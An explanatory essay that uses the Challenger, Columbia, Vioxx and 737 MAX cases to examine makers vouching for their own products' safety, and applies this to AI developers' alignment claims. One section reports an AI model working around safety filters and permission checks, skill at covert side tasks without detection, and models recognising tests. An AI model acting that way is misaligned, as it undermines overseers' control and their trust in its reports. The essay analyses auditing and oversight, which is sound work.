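# Manufacturer self-certification in aviation and pharmaceuticals as a precedent for AI alignment claims

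## What does it mean for a maker to vouch for its own product's safety?

Companies that make hazardous products, such as airliners and medicines, usually run most of the safety tests themselves, and governments have set up different institutions to oversee this testing. A drug company runs clinical trials and a regulator reviews the results. An aircraft manufacturer tests its designs, and some of its own engineers may then approve parts of the work on the regulator's behalf. Companies that develop advanced AI also test their own models and publish findings about whether the models behave as intended, and they hold far more of the relevant evidence than anyone outside.

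Aviation, spaceflight and pharmaceuticals have a long record of makers vouching for the safety of their own products. Three failures are especially well documented: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In each case, the people closest to the product gave assurances that proved wrong, and there is still debate over what they knew and whether an outsider could have discovered it.

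### Safety, grounds and checking

When a maker vouches for a product, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the product is safe, whether the maker has good reason to think it is, and whether someone who does not trust the maker can check.

Whether a product is safe, whether its maker has good reason to say so, and whether anyone else can check are separate questions. A builder who skips the load test may still have put up a sound bridge, but has no good reason to call it safe. A careful manufacturer may run every test its engineers can think of and still miss a flaw that shows up once in ten million hours of use. A company may also be right about its product and have excellent evidence, but if only its staff can see that evidence, everyone else has to take its word. An accident shows that the product was dangerous, but it takes a separate inquiry to establish whether the maker should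 have known. Nor does a clean record show that the maker had good reason to call the product safe, since the record may be due to luck.

A maker's safety claims are hard to check because the people who know the product best are usually not the ones whose word is most credible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an AI company has inside access but also a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have no such conflict but see too little to judge the risk. They argue that publishing more helps only up to a point, because some details are legitimately confidential and others mean little without expert interpretation. An outsider working from published material often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

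How much access a checker needs depends on what they want to rule out. A checker who believes the maker is honest can look for mistakes in the maker's records, but one who suspects deception needs evidence that the maker could not have shaped, which is much harder to get. Brundage and colleagues propose grades of audit that reflect this difference. In the more demanding grades, auditors rely less on the company's word, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error.

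### Four arrangements

Ways of vouching for a product differ in who runs the tests and who decides whether the results are good enough. Four arrangements recur, listed here roughly from least to most independent of the maker.

In the simplest form of vouching, the company tests its product, judges the results and announces that the product is safe. Customers have only the company's word, and they decide whether to believe it.

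Under regulatory review, the company still designs and runs the tests, but officials read the results and can refuse approval. The officials judge independently, although most of their evidence comes from the company.

Under delegation, a regulator authorises outsiders, often the maker's own employees, to make safety findings on its behalf. These employees owe the regulator a duty that ordinary company testers do not, and they see more of the product than a visiting official would. But the company whose product they judge also pays their salaries, so one could reasonably consider delegation less independent than regulatory review.

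The most independent arrangement is a test by a body that the maker neither chooses nor controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories as an example of private evidence of quality. Such a laboratory is separate from the manufacturers whose goods it tests, but the manufacturer normally submits the product and pays the fee. Brundage and colleagues expect the same weakness in AI auditing. They want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine.

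The Challenger case comes close to relying on the maker's word alone. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, vouched for its rocket boosters to NASA, the government agency that both bought them and decided whether to fly. Vioxx is a case of regulatory review. The drug company Merck ran trials, and the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed them. The 737 MAX is a case of delegation. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on Boeing employees to do certification work for it under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme.

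Self-certification, in the literal sense, is a maker's own finding that its product meets a safety standard, accepted without a full independent check. Only the 737 MAX case comes close to this, since Merck could not approve Vioxx itself and Morton Thiokol could not order a shuttle launch.

### Why makers test their own products

The engineers who design a new product generally understand it best, and their employer already owns the test rigs and the data. The company also expects to profit from the product, so it can pay for the testing. To do the same work, a regulator would have to hire those engineers, or others like them, and buy a second set of equipment.

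The FAA says its Aircraft Certification Service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other professionals to oversee nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers, from first design to continued airworthiness in service. The agency believes delegation multiplies the technical expertise available for this work. It has delegated since the 1920s and believes American aviation would have struggled to grow otherwise. It also has a commercial reason to delegate. European and other regulators run similar programmes, so American manufacturers would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to wait for government engineers.

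Pay makes the shortage worse. *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, a Brookings analysis published while the MAX was still out of service, describes how the FAA struggled to attract and keep engineers because companies such as Boeing could pay them more. It cites a 2013 government report in which people outside the FAA carried out over 90 percent of certification tasks. Regulators in other industries also rely on companies to oversee some of their own safety. The US workplace-safety agency exempts some employers from routine inspections if they voluntarily take safety measures, and the Department of Agriculture has handed parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

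The Cato Institute also argues that a public body with enough scientists to second-guess every design decision would be prohibitively expensive. Because such a body would face scrutiny only after something went wrong, it would always ask for more safety than the public would pay for. Cato defends delegation only up to a point, however. It concludes that delegation allows regulation to survive by reducing both its cost and its real effect. Consumers are therefore closer to an unregulated market than they realise, and makers escape the scrutiny that an openly unregulated market would bring.

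Defenders of delegation also say that an aircraft maker has a strong incentive to be careful, because crashes tend to come soon after a mistake and investigators can usually trace them to whoever was responsible. Brookings reports this argument but finds that it failed for the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing was reportedly under pressure to win approval quickly and keep pace with Airbus. The argument is weaker still where harm is slow or hard to trace. Brookings gives the example of environmental regulation, where a mistake may take decades to appear.

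Brookings says delegation is likely to go wrong when the company has something to gain by keeping the regulator uninformed, the regulator lacks the staff or technical knowledge to watch closely, and the company has political influence over the agency. It does not conclude that regulators should stop delegating. More public money would ease the shortage of staff and knowledge but do little about a company's motive to stay silent.

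AI developers test their own models for much the same reasons, but Brundage and colleagues see two limits to the practice. Developers cannot foresee every risk of the systems they build, and they decide how much caution is enough while competing on capability and speed. That competition can put pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or approve a release early. Honest companies can overlook risks as badly as dishonest ones, so they too need someone else to check their work.

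### The quarrel over "self-certification"

The FAA says it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft", because delegates work under strict oversight and the agency itself takes part in testing any new and novel feature. It says that certifying the 737 MAX took about five years and that its own experts, including test pilots, tested the flight-control system in the air. The Cato Institute, however, calls the 737 MAX's certification "corporate self-certification" because Boeing employees, rather than government inspectors, did the actual work.

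The dispute is partly about what "certify" means. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in the sense that it formally approved the design and issued the certificate. But Boeing's employees did much of the work of showing that each system met the rules, and according to Brookings they performed virtually all the analysis of the system that contributed to the crashes. A company can also issue some formal approvals itself. The FAA may authorise members of the company's ODA unit to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, provided that they inspect each aircraft and document the result. The unit sends its paperwork to the agency after issuing the certificate, though experimental certificates need the agency's written approval beforehand.

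Whether the FAA's denial is correct therefore depends on how strict the oversight was. Brookings reports that an independent task force commissioned by the FAA concluded that the agency had failed to monitor Boeing adequately. If that is right, "self-certification" fairly describes how parts of the 737 MAX won approval, though not the system that Congress authorised.

### What an AI developer claims

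An alignment claim is a developer's statement that its AI model pursues what the developer intends and does not covertly work against the developer. Developers usually make such claims in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. System cards can be very long, but according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, they can give little detail about how a developer reached its results.

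A recent example comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, states that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low".

The claim covers only a specific kind of threat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two slightly earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can both pursue a goal on its own and conceal what it is doing. Such a system might take actions that irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model can pose a low risk of that kind and still misbehave. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases, fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission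 checks. The company judged that the model was trying to finish a user's task and had no independent aim.

Misuse by people is a separate matter. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result counts against the model's safety in a broad sense, but it is not evidence that the model has aims of its own.

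*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models of that summer to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By 1 September 2026 Anthropic had raised the rating to "low rather than very low", because disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. When a developer publicly raises its own risk rating, that is some sign of good faith. The change also shows that the earlier rating expressed the company's confidence at the time, which later incidents reduced.

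A grade like this should have an argument behind it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has roughly that form. The company supports its assessment of misalignment risk with eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. It then lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models may have more covert ability, or may recognise more often that they are being tested, than it believes.

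Because this form puts the premises in writing, a critic can challenge a particular one and readers can follow the dispute. The premise about covert capability is an obvious candidate. Weeks after the August report, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, though it argued that this did not raise the overall risk above its August assessment.

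Settling the question would take access to the models and the company's records, which few outsiders have. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and the public version of the August report is redacted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations that tested that model before release, the consultancy Frontier Design and the non-profit METR. Such testers work by agreement with the developer, so the "low" rating is closer to the maker's word than to a test by a body the maker neither chose nor controls.

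## Why was Challenger launched against its engineers' advice?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold weather that was forecast. These engineers knew the boosters best, but Thiokol's managers overruled them and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

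Most of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It took testimony from Thiokol and NASA within weeks of the accident and traced the fault to the booster's design in the 1970s.

### The joint and its seals

Workers assembled each booster at the launch site from four steel segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, a steel tongue on the upper segment fitted into a U-shaped slot on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. A layer of putty shielded them from the heat.

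The O-rings did not fully seal the joint until the motor fired. The Commission explains that at ignition, gas pressed on the putty, which compressed the air behind it, and the air forced the first (primary) O-ring into the gap between the two pieces of steel. The ring had to move quickly because the same pressure bent the steel and widened the gap, a movement known as joint rotation. The gap at the primary ring grew by as much as 0.029 inches and was fully open 0.6 seconds after ignition.

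Rubber springs back more slowly after being squeezed when it is cold. A cold O-ring might therefore fail to follow the widening gap, letting hot gas past before it sealed. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack, and using a warm one to shoving in a sponge. Thiokol had measured the effect in 1985 by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

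The secondary O-ring was meant to catch any gas that got past the primary, but joint rotation pulled the steel away from both rings. Thiokol told NASA in August 1985 that the secondary ring would seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance after that. Much of the argument on the night before the launch was about this timing, because the secondary ring could take over if the primary failed at once, but there might be no working seal left if cold delayed the failure.

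### How damage became acceptable

Thiokol had expected the pressure of ignition to close the joint, but a 1977 test with pressurised water showed that the joint opened instead. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, thought it mattered a great deal. One of them, Leon Ray, recommended a redesign that October and later drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. In one he warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and in the other he called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either. At this stage NASA's engineers doubted the joint and Thiokol defended it, the reverse of the position in January 1986.

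A review committee that NASA set up in 1980 also had doubts. It asked for full-scale firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. NASA answered that tests already done or under way were enough, and that September the committee's propulsion panel accepted the motor's certification on less evidence than the committee had requested. This review was the closest the joint came to an outside check.

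On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected the gas to touch the rings. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", a part whose single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA headquarters then waived the rule that required a backup. Managers at both organisations still assumed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

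After two primary rings burned on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. NASA relied on that margin of about 5 percent to keep flying. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

Two flights in 1985 should have cast doubt on this reasoning. In January the shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, which engineers called blow-by. The grease between the rings was jet black. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". The 18-page briefing was cut to a single page that did not mention temperature by the time the analysis reached NASA's top-level review. In June, engineers took apart a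 nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring was also damaged.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded by placing a "launch constraint" on later flights, which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the seal held, and that people would die if it failed. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the weak secondary seal was a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix.

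In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repair did not exist. When Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused the request and that staff had entered the closure by mistake. Either way, the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review. The certificate Thiokol signed on 9 January 1986, declaring its boosters ready to fly, did not mention the O-rings.

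### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. A later forecast was for about 26°F at launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked for a conference call and urged his colleagues to decide on engineering grounds.

A short first call began at 5:45 pm Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, came away thinking that Thiokol had recommended a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it had only raised some questions that needed looking into.

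The main call started at about 8:45 pm. Boisjoly and his colleagues went through the history of O-ring damage and explained how cold would slow the seal. NASA's staff pressed him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not because he still lacked the data he had been trying to get since October. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also suffered blow-by. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the 53°F flight was blacker and spread further around the joint. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings reached at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

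Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection. Mulloy argued that the data were inconclusive. He said the shuttle had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to write one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He also said something to the effect that NASA might have to wait until April to launch under such a rule. He later told the Commission that people had quoted the remark out of context and that he had only been testing whether Thiokol's limit made sense.

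At about 10:30 pm Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Boisjoly describes the scene in *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*. Jerry Mason, the general manager, said softly that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers and gave up when he saw nobody was listening. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and got cold stares. Mason asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. He then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and only the four senior executives voted.

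Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts that left some differences to judgement. Mason said the caucus brought out a point missed on the call, that a ring with 0.125 inches cut away could still seal. The managers concluded that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen before, and that the secondary ring was in position to seal if the primary failed.

Neither reason answered the engineers' worry. The worst field-joint erosion on record was 0.053 inches, in 1981, which gives a safety factor of about 2.4, not three. Testing how much rubber a ring can lose also does not show how fast a cold ring moves. Hardy had argued that the secondary ring would seal before the joint rotated far, but that was true only if the gas arrived early.

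At about 11 pm Thiokol came back on the line and Kilminster recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, by his own account, was too upset to remember the question. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers beside him and said he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry, but they told him it was not his concern.

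Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider, and he had no contact with the company during the caucus. Mason said that Hardy's "appalled" remark had made little difference to him. The Commission nonetheless concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". The sequence of events supports the conclusion that Marshall's urging led to the reversal, since Thiokol had been united against launching until Marshall objected. The Commission inferred the motive. Boisjoly had warned in July that Thiokol might lose the contract, but he was worried then that the company was fixing the joint too slowly.

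### Who had to prove what

In NASA's readiness reviews, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was fit to fly. Lund testified that this burden of proof was reversed that night. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly felt the same pressure, and a colleague summed up the meeting for him by saying that the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe.

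When evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Both sides agreed that nobody knew how the seals would behave at such temperatures. This ignorance became a reason to launch rather than to wait because the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, instead of Thiokol having to show that it was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that the engineer could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints on Challenger's boosters did not.

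Mulloy argued in his defence that the existing launch rules had worked 24 times, so anyone who wanted a stricter one should justify it. That is reasonable for a flight within past experience, but none of the 24 earlier launches had been anywhere near as cold.

Mulloy and NASA's other managers also argued that the motor was qualified down to 40°F. Mulloy said this limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". That much propellant would barely cool in a few hours, even at 100 degrees below zero, so the limit did nothing to protect the rubber in the joints.

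### What the senior officials did not hear

The people who decided to launch had not been on the call. They included Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight; Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager; and Gene Thomas, the launch director. All three testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

They could easily have known. Lovingood had suggested alerting Aldrich, and Reinartz told the Commission that he had decided against it. At about 11:30 pm, shortly after the teleconference ended, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather facing the ships that were to recover the spent boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that the seals were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it, and that no launch rule prohibited the launch. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, objected that if he had just argued with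 Boeing for two hours over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew more than Moore or Aldrich. By 5 am he had learned that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. He considered the matter settled because Reinartz and Mulloy showed him Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch. The signature made a disputed judgement look like the company's agreed view.

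### The flights missing from the comparison

During the teleconference, the managers compared temperatures only for flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Seven flights had damaged O-rings in field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and the warmest had the most damaged joints, so cold does not appear to matter among these flights.

The picture changes when the undamaged flights go in. The shuttle had flown 24 times, and engineers had been able to inspect the boosters from 23 of those flights, the other pair having sunk. Sorted by the joint temperatures that the Commission later published, they look like this:

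| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

All four flights launched below 65°F had joint damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. The undamaged flights matter because they show how often the joints were undamaged in warm weather.

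Cold flights had damage more often than warm ones even after accounting for a change in how NASA tested the field joints. In 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which blew more holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. This is a rival explanation for the damage because all four cold flights came after the change. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 90 times.

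The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, and the University of Waterloo has used its introduction to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They took the same 23 flights, each with six field joints, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance that a given primary O-ring suffers damage at temperature *T*, the model is

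ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

where the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely in the cold. Fitted to these flights, the model raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent for each degree of cooling. At 31°F it gives each primary ring roughly an 80 percent chance of damage, or about five damaged rings out of six. The three statisticians also fitted a version that asks only whether a flight had any damage, which avoids assuming that the six joints on one flight behave independently. Both versions showed strong evidence that temperature mattered.

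Earlier shuttle flights had all survived joint damage, so to estimate the risk of catastrophe, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley had to account for the further failures that would let gas escape through the joint. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

The 13 percent estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The temperature of the joint is also in doubt. The Commission's list of flights gives 31°F for Challenger, its analysis of the wreck puts the coldest part of the failed joint at about 28°F, and the U.S. House of Representatives (1986) reported a Thiokol calculation of 16°F. The statisticians also knew from the start which part had failed. Still, their data existed before the launch, and a risk far smaller than 13 percent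 would have justified a delay. But an estimated 13 percent risk of disaster could not have met the demand to prove that the seals would fail.

### Were the charts to blame?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data display, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they had the right conclusion but that none of their charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. He drew that graph himself and argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

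Boisjoly, Wade Robison and two colleagues replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They said that the engineers did not have O-ring temperatures that night for all the earlier flights, and that Tufte's graph mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures as if they were the same. They also said that he had plotted the wrong effect, because his scale combined several kinds of damage when the engineers were worried specifically about blow-by.

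The testimony supports much of the reply. The 53°F figure, for example, came from a special calculation for one flight. Boisjoly had also warned that cold stiffens rubber, a physical reason for the danger that does not depend on a trend across flights. The reply shows that the engineers were not careless that evening, but someone could have collected the temperatures during the year after the January 1985 flight. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out the analysis that would have revealed the link between low temperature and O-ring damage.

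IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the accident partly to NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities of failure, and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

Feynman found a similar gap when he asked people at NASA to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle. In an appendix to the Commission's report, he wrote that the estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to about 1 in 100,000, from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle launch, and the 24 flights before it were too few to support the managers' figure. Feynman thought their confidence had no sound basis. His numbers came from interviews and documents, not a systematic survey, so they are better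 evidence of disagreement inside NASA than of the true risk.

### Misconduct or routine?

The Commission called the decision to launch flawed and blamed it largely on blocked communication. It found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems rather than report them upwards. It thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the senior officials had known all the facts. On this account, people lower down knew about the danger and failed to pass it on.

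The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed, arguing in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time damage appeared in the joint, engineers and managers studied it, decided it was within a tolerable margin and flew again, and the new level of damage became the standard for judging the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, people who had accepted the joint many times saw an objection based on soot and stiff rubber as too weak to overturn their earlier findings.

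The two accounts overlap. The Commission also said that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept the damage, and Feynman compared the process to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next risk seem smaller. They differ on whether individuals broke the rules and whether better information would have stopped the launch.

For the years before the launch, the evidence favours Vaughan's account. Thiokol's engineers had helped justify earlier flights, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its procedures did not require a report each time. In August 1985, headquarters received a detailed history of the damage, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the theory of blocked communication. The Commission said this history should have led to corrective action before the next flight, but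 headquarters let the flights continue.

But the managers did not always follow the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Habit also does not fully explain the decision on the last night. The engineers had stopped accepting the risk, and Reinartz chose not to tell Aldrich, although a colleague had advised him to. Aldrich and Thomas never had the chance to judge the objection. Thomas testified that he would have stopped the launch. That is easy to say afterwards, but Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol that night suggests that a "no" from the engineers could still have influenced the decision.

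The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the main fault was that warnings were not passed on, new reporting lines should help. But if Vaughan is right that NASA had learned to see the damage as normal, people could pass the same reassurances along the new lines. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 made that possibility hard to dismiss.

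## Did NASA's safety reforms after Challenger last?

NASA permanently fixed the rocket joint, but many of its management reforms had lapsed by 1 February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing another crew of seven. Investigators found that NASA had repeated much of what went wrong in 1986, while its managers believed it had a strong safety culture.

### What the Rogers Commission asked for

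The first of the nine recommendations in the Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986) deals with the joint. The Commission wanted a new design, tested over the full range of operating temperatures. It also wanted the National Research Council, an independent body that advises the US government on science and engineering, to form a committee that would review the design and the tests and report directly to the Administrator, NASA's head.

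After Challenger, NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster joint instead of just banning launches in cold weather, which would have been quicker. *The Recovery*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, explains why. The agency's accident team ran 300 tests on 20 versions of the joint and found that cold was only one of several conditions that could make it leak. Others were holes in the putty and booster segments that had sagged out of round on the railway journey from Utah. The new joint had a third O-ring, a steel lip to limit the joint's rotation, and electric heaters. The shuttle flew again in September 1988, and no booster joint caused another accident in its remaining 23 years of service.

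The Commission also recommended changes to how the shuttle programme was managed. Booster managers at Marshall had felt more accountable to their own centre than to the programme, and money and information often bypassed the programme manager. The Commission asked NASA to put all shuttle funding and work under that manager, record its launch-readiness reviews and bring more astronauts into management. NASA moved control of the shuttle to its Washington headquarters. Richard Truly, a former astronaut, had become head of space flight a few weeks after the accident.

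The Rogers Commission also wanted a headquarters safety office that was independent of the programmes it checked, with authority over safety work throughout NASA and enough staff to oversee it. Its chief would report directly to the Administrator. NASA created the office in July 1986, but safety staff at the field centres still depended on the centres and programmes for their budgets.

William Lucas, Marshall's director, and Wiley Bunn, who ran its quality office, thought the Commission had misunderstood how the centre worked. They did not deny that the office was small. In 1965 Marshall's Quality Laboratory had 629 people and tested hardware independently, whereas by 1985 the quality office had 88 inspectors, who tracked problems that others had reported. But Bunn said in *The Recovery* that his office relied on the centre's engineering laboratories, which had judged the joint safe, so his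 staff had no reason to object. An office like Bunn's would probably have reached the same verdict whoever its chief reported to, because it did no analysis of its own.

### Foam strikes become routine

The shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later a large piece of insulating foam from its main fuel tank struck its left wing. During re-entry sixteen days later, the damage let hot gas into the wing.

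The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines why NASA kept flying with a known foam problem and why managers dismissed the foam strike on Columbia despite their engineers' concern. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both the Challenger and Columbia inquiries, remarked on the "echoes" of Challenger.

Like O-ring erosion, foam strikes violated the shuttle's design requirements. After the first strike, engineers concluded that the orbiter could tolerate the damage, and that decision became a precedent that made later strikes look normal. Foam often damaged the heat-resistant tiles, but because NASA already expected to replace tiles after each flight, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. On about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures, foam had come off the same part of the tank that shed it on Columbia's last flight.

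After Challenger, NASA began to label problems "in-family" if they fell within its experience and "out-of-family" if they did not, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. Foam strikes counted as in-family, so the reform made them easier to ignore.

In October 2002, the biggest piece of foam yet hit and damaged one of the boosters. Managers had classed every earlier loss of foam from that part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly, but they gave this one a lower status and put off the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. Nobody had tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

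The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, arguing that someone playing that game knows death may be imminent, while NASA's staff, who judged the foam one launch at a time, did not. The Board also found no trail of worried memos about foam like the one booster engineers had left about O-rings. Columbia therefore fits Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance even better than Challenger does. But the Board drew heavily on her book, so its agreement with her does not independently confirm her idea.

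NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents without a major incident, and its staff took comfort from that record and the many changes since 1986. But the record was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a 1-in-100 risk, the figure Feynman heard from working engineers, NASA would still have had about a 40% chance of flying all 87 safely.

### A request for pictures

The day after the launch, engineers at several NASA centres were studying film of the strike without waiting for orders. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center asked the department directly, but shuttle managers cancelled the request and apologised to Defense officials for bypassing "proper channels".

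The Debris Assessment Team also asked for pictures. Managers told it to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for them but did not explain how. To justify the request, the team had to show that the foam threatened the shuttle, which it could not do without pictures of the wing.

Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand in 1986 and had one evening to meet it. Columbia's engineers had about two weeks, and there were more of them, so time pressure alone cannot explain why they failed to persuade anyone.

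Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a computer model of debris damage. Boeing's analysts applied it to an impact 400 times outside its validated limits, and NASA's own engineers did not know the model well enough to judge its results. The team called its analysis incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out those warnings when summarizing its presentation aloud for the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the group, asked whether anyone had anything to add, and the engineers stayed silent.

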